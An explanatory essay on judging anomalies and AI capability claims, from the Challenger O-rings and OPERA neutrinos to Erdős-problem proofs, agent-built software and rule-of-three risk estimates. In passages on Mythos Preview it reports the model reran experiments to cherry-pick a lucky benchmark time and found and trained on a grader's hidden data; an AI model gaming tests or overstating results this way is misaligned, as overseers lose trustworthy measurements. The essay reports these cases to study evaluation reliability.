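NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven on 28 January 1986 because a joint in one of its booster rockets leaked hot gas. The design did not allow for any damage to the rubber O-rings meant to seal these joints, but engineers found one partly eroded after the shuttle program's second flight, in 1981.

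When NASA found erosion in the space shuttle's O-rings, its engineers investigated, calculated that an eroded ring would still seal, and kept flying. Damage appeared on later flights, and each safe return made it look more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, objected to the claim that a ring eroded by a third of its radius had a safety factor of three. He argued that any erosion meant something was wrong, because the design didn't call for any. A forecaster who refits a trend after each surprise can make the same mistake, because the next surprise will then look small.

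NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights, and seven had heat damage to the rings in these joints. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that cold would stiffen the rubber. They recommended against launching below 12°C, the lowest joint temperature on any previous flight, and the forecast was below freezing. But their evidence looked weak, because joint temperatures on the seven flights with damage ranged from 12°C to 24°C, with no obvious pattern. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

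The pattern is much clearer with the 16 undamaged flights included:

| Joint temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 18°C | 4 | 0 |
| Above 18°C | 3 | 16 |

If damage had nothing to do with temperature, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones is:

$$\frac{7\times6\times5\times4}{23\times22\times21\times20} \approx 0.004$$

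The chance of a pattern like this arising by luck is about 1 in 250. Someone who tried many possible causes would find one by luck more often, but the engineers already suspected the cold and had a physical reason to. All 23 results were available before the launch, but the engineers missed the pattern because they looked only at flights on which something had gone wrong.

### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

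OPERA, an experiment under an Italian mountain, timed neutrinos sent from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, 730 km away. The first version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The statistical error was 6.9 nanoseconds and the estimated systematic error 7.4, for a combined error of about 10. The gap was therefore six standard deviations, and errors of the stated size would produce one that large only about once in a billion tries.

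The error bars covered only the errors that the researchers knew about. There was also strong evidence against OPERA's result, in which neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light by about 25 parts per million. In 1987 detectors had caught neutrinos from a star that exploded about 168,000 light years away. At the speed OPERA measured, they would have arrived about four years before the light. They arrived only hours before it, which limited any difference in speed to 2 parts per billion. Those neutrinos had far less energy than OPERA's, so an effect that grew with energy could have gone undetected, but it would have had to grow very steeply.

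OPERA had looked for a fault for months before going public. CERN (2011) announced the result as an anomaly that needed independent measurements, and called a change to Einstein's theory an unlikely explanation. In November OPERA repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses, which let it match each neutrino to the pulse that produced it. About 20 neutrinos showed the same early arrival. This ruled out one possible error, but the repeat used the same timing system, so the two results should have agreed whether that system was faulty or the neutrinos really were faster than light.

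In February 2012 the OPERA team found two possible faults, one that would have made the neutrinos look too slow and another that would have made them look too fast. The physicist Strassler discussed an initial report that the second fault, a bad cable connector, exactly accounted for the neutrinos' apparent 60-nanosecond early arrival. In March ICARUS, a neighbouring experiment with its own timing system, reported that seven neutrinos had arrived on time. Those seven were much better evidence than OPERA's extra 20 neutrinos. In June measurements from four experiments, including OPERA, agreed with the speed of light, and the corrected paper by Adam and colleagues put the early arrival at 6.5 nanoseconds, well within the measurement error.

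### LK-99

On 22 July 2023, South Korean researchers claimed that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure. A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, and no known material did so at normal pressure above roughly −140°C. The researchers reported a sharp drop in resistance at about 105°C and released a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet.

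Large jumps above a trend are sometimes real. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), physicists had understood their theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243°C). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and in 1987 another did so above 90 kelvin. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, so the second discovery equalled about 140 years of progress at that rate. Other laboratories soon reproduced it.

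LK-99 was also easy to make from common ingredients, so dozens of groups tried. Early on, one Chinese group filmed a floating fleck, and calculations at an American national laboratory showed electronic features that some superconductors share. Many people online took these results as confirmation, although ordinary magnetism can also lift one edge of a sample and the original samples were visibly impure.

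Impurities explained why LK-99 had looked like a superconductor. Making it also produces copper sulphide, whose resistance falls sharply at about 104°C because its crystal structure changes. Researchers in Beijing measured that drop, and others showed that magnetic impurities could explain the partial floating. In mid-August, less than a month after the original claim, a group in Stuttgart grew pure crystals of the compound and found that they were insulators.

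### Uranus, Mercury and Kuhn

Even when an anomaly is real, it may not be clear which belief to change. By the 1840s Uranus was about two arcminutes from its predicted position, roughly a fifteenth of the width of the full moon. Some astronomers wondered whether Newton's law of gravity failed so far from the Sun. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England instead kept the law and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin searched for the planet and found Neptune on the first night, within one degree of the position Le Verrier had given.

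In 1859 Le Verrier found a similar problem with Mercury. The point in its orbit closest to the Sun was shifting 38 arcseconds a century faster than the known planets could explain (later measurements gave 43). He again proposed an unseen planet, or a group of small ones, this time inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer said he had seen one cross the Sun, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. Others reported sightings during an eclipse in 1878, but no one could confirm them.

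Le Verrier's success with Neptune made his second proposal, the planet Vulcan, more plausible. Astronomers could test it by searching near the Sun during eclipses and watching for Vulcan to cross the Sun's face at predicted times. If each good search had an even chance of finding a real Vulcan, five failures would have divided the odds that it existed by 32. But the failures didn't explain Mercury's extra motion. In 1894 Asaph Hall pointed out that gravity would produce that motion if it weakened with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2, but the Moon's orbit later ruled that out.

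In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the extra turn per orbit as:

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi GM}{c^2 a(1-e^2)}$$

$G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the Sun's mass, $c$ the speed of light, $a$ half the orbit's longest diameter and $e$ a measure of how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury, the formula gives about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds, with no constant adjusted to fit.

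Few astronomers had abandoned Newton over Mercury in the meantime. The historian Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), thought this was normal. Every theory has some results that don't fit, and scientists usually treat them as puzzles to solve within it. Kuhn argued that an anomaly becomes more serious if it challenges the theory's basic principles, prevents people from doing something they need to do, or goes unexplained for a long time despite the efforts of the field's best researchers. Even then, scientists don't give up a theory until they have a replacement. This describes scientists' behaviour well, but it isn't always good advice for forecasters, who can stop relying on a trend without a better one by widening the range of their forecasts.

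### How common are large jumps?

These cases are famous because they turned out dramatically, so we can't use them to estimate how often anomalies are real. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in 38 technology trends, from the height of buildings to the performance of chess programs.

The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The increase of 200 equals 100 years of progress, but five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. They counted jumps of more than 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke from a well-established trend.

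The study found 88 jumps of more than 10 years of progress, of which 39 were large. Fourteen were both large and robust, and these came from ten events, including nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and the 1987 superconductor. About 32% of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. On average, 1.4% of new data points in a trend were large, robust jumps.

These percentages are probably too high for technology in general. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says the researchers collected around ninety suggestions of possible jumps, partly by offering a reward and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, and then favoured promising cases with available data. AI Impacts therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound.

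In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged that 12 (24%) had seen a big jump. Sempere guessed that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which gives 4 in 50, or about 8%. This method avoids choosing technologies because they jumped, but the classifications depend on quick personal judgements. Someone familiar with AI Impacts' work replied that the two projects had examined eight of the same subjects, and that AI Impacts had found jumps in three.

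Neither figure helps much in judging surprises as small as o1 or Mythos Preview. o1 was about 16 months ahead of the old ECI trend and Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's, both far below AI Impacts' minimum of 10 years. The two AI trends in the study, image recognition and chess, had no jumps that large either. In chess, a 2008 program stood out even though it was only four years ahead of the trend.

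Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the study's 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change came with a jump. Grace concludes that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Part of the link may come from the method, because when growth speeds up, the first points on the new path are compared with the old one and so can count as jumps.

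Some jumps were real but did not change the trend for a long time. In the 1850s the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the Great Eastern, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it. It lost money, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years. The ship's measurements were correct, but a forecaster who raised the trend to match them would have overestimated the size of new ships for decades.

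Forecasters could have predicted some of the other jumps by tracking the newer technology as well as the headline trend. Until 1919 ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic, although planes had been getting faster and flying further for years. When planes could fly far enough to cross without stopping, the record speed immediately rose about fourfold. Grace thinks forecasters could also have predicted the jump that came with intercontinental missiles in 1957 by comparing rockets with planes in a similar way.

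### What separated the real from the false

| Case | Main reason for doubt at the time | First check with separate equipment | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone hole | Models, South Pole readings | Disagreed, wrongly | Nearly two years |
| Fission | All known nuclear reactions | Agreed | Weeks |
| Challenger | Safe returns despite damage | Not needed, since nobody disputed the damage | Four years, ending in the accident |
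| Neutrinos | Relativity, the 1987 supernova | Disagreed, rightly | Nine months |
| LK-99 | Impure samples | Mixed, then disagreed | Under a month |
| Uranus | Success of Newton's law | Agreed | About 25 years |
| Mercury | Success of Newton's law | Agreed | 56 years |

Independent replication was the best guide available at the time, but the ozone case shows that the check itself can be wrong. Suppose a NASA scientist in 1984 had given the ageing satellite a 10% chance of being faulty and the South Pole station a 2% chance. When the two disagreed, the scientist should have concluded that there was about an 84% chance the satellite was at fault. Blaming the satellite would have been reasonable but wrong, because the error was in the station's data. A third source, Halley Bay, had data that could have corrected the mistake, but didn't send them to the international archive that NASA used.

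Having a mechanism for an anomaly was only a limited guide to whether it was real. Meitner and Frisch explained fission almost immediately, but theoretical calculations also supported the mistaken claim about LK-99, and physicists still don't agree on how the 1987 superconductor works. A mechanism for the error was much more informative if it matched the anomaly quantitatively. A faulty connector accounted for OPERA's 60-nanosecond discrepancy, and copper sulphide changes structure at almost exactly the temperature at which LK-99's resistance had dropped. Nobody had either explanation when the results were announced, although anyone who knew the chemistry of copper sulphide could have found the second.

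Persistence ruled out chance but not faulty equipment, since OPERA's error persisted through 15,000 neutrinos and a repeat experiment. The pattern of an anomaly was often more informative. Ozone fell only in spring and only near the pole, which is hard to explain by a broken instrument. OPERA's neutrinos were all early by about the same amount, which is what a clock error would produce. In AI, a fault in one benchmark should affect scores on that benchmark but not on others, so a forecaster can compare scores across benchmarks as soon as a surprising model comes out. Changepoint methods usually work from a single series of scores, so they can't detect this pattern.

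How long it took to confirm or refute each anomaly depended largely on how hard it was to check. Laboratories could test fission and LK-99 within days, so people lost little by waiting for the results. A second neutrino measurement needed another large detector, and a longer ozone record needed more Antarctic springs. In the early 1980s, the British Antarctic Survey considered ending its ozone measurements at Halley Bay to save money, because nothing seemed to be changing.

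Delaying Challenger's launch would have done little harm compared with losing the shuttle, and NASA could have delayed it without first settling what had caused the earlier damage. In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used only data from before the accident to estimate that a launch at −1°C had at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic failure in these joints, compared with about 2% at 16°C.

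## What does a single impressive demonstration prove?

One verified success proves that a system can do something under the conditions of the demonstration. It is weak evidence of how often the system would succeed again, and weaker evidence that AI in general is improving faster. Each of these three conclusions needs different evidence, though people often draw them all at once.

One verified success is enough to show that an AI system can do something, such as solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Showing that it succeeds reliably requires counting its failures too, on tasks chosen without knowing the results. Measuring the rate of progress requires results from several systems on the same tasks. Two systems of different ages can show improvement, but it takes at least three to show that improvement has sped up.

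A model may be able to solve a task without solving it reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's longest software tasks at least some of the time, but only four of them reliably, as Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. An honest video could show it succeeding at any of the 14, but on ten of them a second attempt might well fail.

### What selection hides

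If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 18% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 87% |
| 10% | 10% | 88% | over 99% |
| 50% | 50% | over 99% | over 99% |

A developer whose system works 1% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. If the developer publishes only the success, it will look the same as a success from a system that works every time.

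By Bayes' rule, a successful demonstration is weaker evidence of reliability when the developer chose it from many attempts. Suppose a viewer wants to know whether a system succeeds half the time or 1% of the time. If the developer made one attempt, a success is 50 times as probable from the better system. If the developer made 200 attempts and showed the best, at least one success is only about 1.15 times as probable. If the viewer thinks these two cases are equally likely, the ratio is about 1.7. So a demonstration with an undisclosed number of attempts is very little evidence of reliability, even if it is real.

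The same thing happens when a developer tries 200 different problems once each and announces the one that worked.

### The unit distance result

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows barely faster than $n$, at most $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ is a quantity that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model replaced Erdős's square grid with a more complicated arrangement based on algebraic number theory, which gives at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for some fixed $\delta > 0$. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

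This is about as good as an existence proof gets. Mathematicians can check every step, and Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) verified a simplified version, which they published in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. The model could not have copied the answer, since the problem was open and most experts expected the opposite result. Human involvement also seems to have been small. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), one person ran the model and two others verified the proof. However, the techniques were not new, and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new.

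In its announcement, OpenAI said it had tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" but did not say how many problems it tried or how many the model solved. After verifying the proof, OpenAI measured how often the model could solve the unit distance problem again. With the largest budget, it succeeded about half the time, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*. That rules out a one-in-200 fluke on this problem. But OpenAI chose this problem for the test because the model had already solved it, so the result can't be extended to other problems.

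Rybin (2026), in *On LLM Math Capabilities*, estimated that GPT-5.5 Pro, a public model, solves about 0.4% of minor open problems in one attempt. He asked whether the model has the same small chance of solving every problem or can solve only a few of them. If it has the same chance on every problem, 200 attempts at each would solve 55% of them. If it can solve only a few, the extra attempts would achieve nothing. Rybin guessed that the second case was closer to the truth.

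A controlled test in September supports him. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, fixed a list of 68 open conjectures in advance. Bloom, who runs the main website of Erdős problems, chose them for interest and difficulty. Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Astra then had further attempts, some with larger budgets or a different setup:

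| Erdős problem | Successes by GPT-6 Astra, all attempts |
|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 other conjectures | 0 of 172 |

Astra succeeded in about 7% of these attempts. If every conjecture had been equally hard for it, the chance of six successes in six attempts on any one of them would have been less than one in a million. Its ability clearly varies a lot between problems, so repeated success on one problem doesn't show how a model would do on another.

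The same selection effect applies to costs. The cheapest solution cost $47, but Adamczewski and Bloom spent over $220,000 on all the attempts that produced the five solutions. Rybin estimated that the unit distance proof cost under $100, but that covers only the successful run.

### Did the proof show faster progress?

Understanding AI described the unit distance result as a substantial step but not a radical break. Three years earlier, language models had struggled with arithmetic. In 2025 they began to do very well in school competitions, and by January 2026 they were contributing to research in limited ways. Soon after the announcement, a postdoctoral researcher found that GPT-5.5, which was already public, could disprove the conjecture if given a small hint. A hint can help a lot, especially once people know the conjecture is false. But the finding suggests that much of the ability had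 existed for some time before anyone noticed, and that the date of a demonstration depends partly on when somebody thought to try.

FrontierMath Erdős is better evidence about progress because older and newer models attempted the same problems. The headline scores alone are weak evidence, since both solutions would have come from the same model one time in five even if all five models had been equally good. The repeated runs are much more convincing. Leaving out the original benchmark run, Astra solved #74 five times out of five and #126 three times out of three, always for under $300, while the other models had each failed once at both problems. If the models were equally good, the successes would be divided that way by chance about once in 4,400 tries. This shows that Astra, the newest model, was better at those two problems, but five models released within months of each other can't show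 whether progress was speeding up.

Later results on the list are more useful for that. Epoch AI (2026) counts 17 of the problems as solved by 29 October, with or without AI. Bloom had picked the list in August, so the choice could not have depended on which problems were about to be solved.

### A browser and a compiler

A proof is either valid or invalid, but software can partly work, so what a software demonstration shows depends on what the developer promised.

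On 14 January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, described an experiment in which agents spent nearly a week building a web browser from scratch and wrote over a million lines of code. Cursor showed a video but gave no instructions for running the browser. Two days later, in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes (2026) reported that the code did not compile and that they had found no version that did among the previous 100 saved.

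Cursor soon added instructions, and by 19 January Willison (2026) had the browser working on his own computer. It displayed Google's home page and his blog legibly, with obvious glitches. So the existence claim was true, at least in the modest sense that agents can write a program that displays real web pages. But readers could not have learned this from what Cursor published on the 14th, and embedding-shapes was right to ask for a version people could run.

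"From scratch" was an overstatement. In Willison's *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Lin, the engineer behind the project, explains that the agents had switched off JavaScript, which most modern sites need, because their own engine for it wasn't finished. They had also used existing libraries, including one for page layout. Lin had never told them which parts to write themselves. The task was otherwise very well specified, since the agents had copies of the official web standards and reference images to compare their output with.

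Lin could stop a run but not steer it once it had started, so the agents worked on their own during each run. But he had been working on the idea since November, improving the browser alongside the system for coordinating agents, and "a week" refers only to the longest run.

The project's size was also a poor measure of its difficulty. About 2,000 agents worked on it at once at its peak. Later that month, embedding-shapes directed a single agent for three days and produced a basic browser in 20,000 lines of code, without using any libraries written in the same programming language. Willison had expected such a project to need a sophisticated team of agents and millions of lines.

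Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, disclosed much more about a similar project the following month. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, he describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The finished compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for three types of processor.

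The agents wrote the compiler without active supervision, but most of Carlini's own effort went into the tests and tools around them. When they began compiling the Linux kernel, all 16 kept hitting the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini resolved this with a test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with the new one. If the kernel failed, the fault had to be in those remaining files. The test was possible only because a good C compiler already existed, so the project is much stronger evidence that agents can rebuild known software than that they can build something new. The agents had no internet access, but they could still have learned from the many existing compilers in their training data.

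Carlini also listed the compiler's limitations. It relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it generated ran more slowly than code from GCC with all optimisations turned off. Willison reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed it and thought it resembled a competent textbook implementation of the kind a strong undergraduate team might produce.

The compiler is better evidence of progress than the browser because Carlini had set the same task for earlier Claude models. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 made one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 made one that could compile Linux. But Carlini was also learning to design better tests, so some of the improvement may have come from him.

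### Claims that shrank

In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some Anthropic staff reported that it had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than first reported or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, the full timeline made it harder to tell who deserved the credit.

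Some shrinkage was predictable. First impressions contain errors, and people mostly report the contributions that look largest, which are often the ones they overestimated. Suppose the true sizes of contributions and the errors in first impressions both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. A contribution that looks four units above average will then be, on average, two units above it.

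Anthropic acknowledged that checking only the positive claims introduced some selection bias. Nobody looked for contributions that staff had overlooked or underrated. Anthropic also had a reason to prefer the smaller estimates, since a model that made major discoveries on its own would have been closer to the company's capability threshold. Outsiders can't examine the individual cases. The episode is good evidence that first reports of this kind tend to overstate a model's contribution, but it doesn't reliably show how much this model contributed overall.

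Mythos Preview also selected its own results. After one task to make a program faster, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although the typical time was about 7.58. The record was about two standard deviations below the typical time, and chance alone would produce a reading that low in about two of every hundred runs.

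### What to ask about a demonstration

The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that evidence about AI's mathematical ability mostly comes from uncontrolled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom list his four objections (unreported failures, undisclosed costs, unclear human help and possible copying from the literature) and add that nobody compares models systematically. A forecaster can turn each objection into a question.

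The number of attempts is the most useful thing to know, but it helps only if the successes are clearly defined. In May 2026 Google DeepMind announced that an agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. The nine were formal statements belonging to seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of those problems as unambiguously solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts that an earlier DeepMind-led team searched 700 problems marked as open and found four new solutions and nine forgotten ones. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include nine solutions already in the literature and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

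People can easily mistake an old answer for a new one. On Christmas Day 2025, two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced what they believed was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by a language model. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Another supposedly open problem, #397, turned out to be a question from a 2012 contest for choosing China's olympiad team, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Testers can avoid this mistake by using unpublished work. Outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning research task, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6.

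Human help can come from prompts, hints, tests or the choice of problem. A success with such help is still evidence, but it shows what a person and a model can do together. For some risks that is the right thing to measure, because a criminal using the model can help it too.

A forecaster should also ask whether earlier or rival models could do the same if someone prompted them well. In 2026 Barreto and Price got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a research problem from another Epoch benchmark. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that when Epoch then tried the problem in its own standard setup, models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could all solve it at least some of the time. The first solution therefore demonstrated an ability that several current models shared.

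Finally, someone other than the model needs to check the result. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post 100- to 200-page papers that an AI has written and checked but no human has read. Automatic scores need checking too. In one of Anthropic's research tests, Mythos Preview found the data the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on it. Anthropic caught this by examining the records of each attempt, and excluded the affected scores.

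### What a failure proves

Failed demonstrations invite the opposite mistake. If a system fails $n$ times in a row, its true success rate is probably below about:

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

After 200 failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 1.5%. That limit applies only to attempts made in the same way. A better prompt or a working tool can raise the success rate well above it.

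In *h1* (2026), for example, the theorem-proving system failed in all 16 attempts at Erdős problem #125 because each run ended when the proof-checking software took too long to respond. DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which uses the same Gemini 3.1 Pro model, had already solved the problem. The 16 failures were therefore evidence almost entirely about the software around the model rather than the model itself.

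Prompts can matter as much as tools. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little headway on a problem if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they led it to believe the problem was easier than it was. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, open for more than half a century, after its users told it not to give up, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. Time limits can hide ability too. Anthropic treats some outside tests of Mythos Preview as a lower bound on its ability because the testers didn't have time to let it run many experiments.

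People could explain away every failure by saying the testers missed the ability, so it matters how hard the testers tried. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. If a thorough test would reveal the ability 80% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to 17%. If a quick test would reveal it only 20% of the time, a failure lowers the chance only to 44%.

### When one success is enough

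Some safety arguments depend on a model being unable to do something. For example, a company might argue that its model can't complete a certain kind of cyberattack, so strong protections against that use are unnecessary. The company is claiming that no attempt will succeed, so a single verified success refutes the argument, regardless of the success rate or the trend.

Anthropic's tests of AI research ability worked this way. If a model failed a set of automated research tasks, Anthropic could conclude that it lacked skills it would probably need to speed up research dramatically. Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, did too well on the tasks for this argument to work, as Anthropic accepted. Anthropic then needed a different reason to think Mythos Preview was below the threshold, although the results didn't prove that it was above it.

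A low success rate may not be reassuring either. An attacker who can easily retry and can tell when an attempt has worked can keep trying until one succeeds, just as a developer can when looking for something to show. At a 1% success rate, 200 attempts give an 87% chance of a successful attack. If each failed attempt carries a 5% risk of the attacker being caught and stopped, the chance of success falls to about 17%, even with unlimited attempts. A company that can no longer argue that its model is incapable can still argue that it would catch misuse in time, but it needs evidence that its monitoring works.

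A success has to match the claim it is supposed to refute. The unit distance proof refuted the claim that AI could not solve a prominent open problem by itself, but not the claim that AI can't break into a power station's control system, where the model would have to act on a live network and couldn't discard its failed attempts without anyone noticing them.

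## How much should one incident change an estimate of risk?

One incident should change a risk estimate a lot if the estimate was based on little relevant experience, and only slightly if it was based on a long record under similar conditions. The relevant record for AI agents is usually short because the models, their tools and the number of copies running all change within months.

### What a clean record shows

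The 3/*n* limit on a system's success rate after repeated failures also applies to accidents. If each of $n$ independent trials has a probability $p$ of ending in an accident, the chance of no accidents is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper limit:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate the highest plausible rate of an event that has not yet happened, by dividing three by the number of trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without a death. A company whose agents have completed 10,000 runs without a serious incident can be fairly confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. If it then launches a million runs, that record is still consistent with up to 300 incidents.

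The limit also assumes that the company would have noticed every incident. If its monitoring catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. The limit holds only while conditions stay the same, so the company needs to start a new record for a stronger model, or for the same model with internet access.

The rule of three ignores anything people knew before the trials began. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new contrast agent for medical scans. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk below 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's. But even the old agent would cause no serious reactions in 167 patients about 78% of the time. Winkler and colleagues start from a prior centred on the old risk and worth 28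 patients' data. After the 167 patients, their best estimate is 0.022% and their 95% upper limit is 0.11%.

A prior worth 28 patients is weak, so new data can easily raise the estimate as well as lower it. If the 168th patient had a serious reaction, the best estimate would rise from 0.022% to 0.53%, about 25 times as high.

An upper limit isn't always the cautious choice. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. Using the rule-of-three upper limit for the test's false-positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder was about 2%. Using the best estimate of the rate, it was 5.3%. Similarly, a company that tries to be careful by assuming a high false-alarm rate for its safety monitor will dismiss too many alarms.

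### One event and two priors

Suppose two forecasters both expect 0.1 serious incidents a year, and then one happens within a year. A standard way to update a rate is to treat the prior as if it were earlier data, with $a$ events in $T$ years, and add the new data, with $k$ events in $t$ years:

$$\text{new rate} = \frac{a+k}{T+t}$$

One forecaster's estimate carries as much weight as ten years of data with one event, while the other's carries only as much as a single year with a tenth of an event. Nobody can observe a tenth of an event, but the fraction expresses how little evidence supports the second estimate.

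| What the prior is worth | Rate before | After a year with no incident | After a year with one incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years of data | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 10 years of data | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 1 year of data | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

The two forecasters had the same best estimate before the incident, but their estimates differ by a factor of three after it. A forecaster therefore needs to state both the estimated rate and how much evidence it rests on.

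Forecasters can learn little about agents that can run code on a network from logs of chatbots that could only write text, so they might reasonably count ten years of those logs as a few months of data from the agents.

The expected rate of incidents also depends on how many agents are running. Suppose the rate of 0.1 incidents a year came from a time when a company ran a tenth as many agents as it does now. At the same risk per agent, the company should now expect one incident a year, so one incident in a year would be no reason to think that agents had become more dangerous.

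### Learning from near misses

Industries with few accidents can get more data from events that almost became accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme to do this since 1979. When something goes wrong at a plant, analysts take a model of the plant's safeguards, mark the ones that failed, and calculate the chance that the rest would have failed too and damaged the reactor core. They call the event a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if at least one in a thousand. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. Nobody was hurt, but the analysts put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

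Suppose a disaster at a plant requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails one time in 100. An incident in which two fail and the third holds had a one in 100 chance of becoming a disaster. Five such incidents a year imply an average of 0.05 disasters a year, or one every 20 years, even if the plant has never had one.

Those five events may also mean the model is wrong. If the safeguards failed independently, exactly two of the three would fail together in only about 3 of every 10,000 tests. If double failures are much more frequent than that, they probably have a common cause, and the third safeguard may be weaker than the analysts assumed.

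In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) point out that after a near miss between two planes, an airline can conclude that its system is dangerous, because the planes came so close, or that it is safe, because they didn't collide. They suggest that an organisation with little history can learn more by studying each event in greater detail and from more points of view, and by working through events that nearly happened. They also warn that the interpretation people in an organisation agree on may be wrong.

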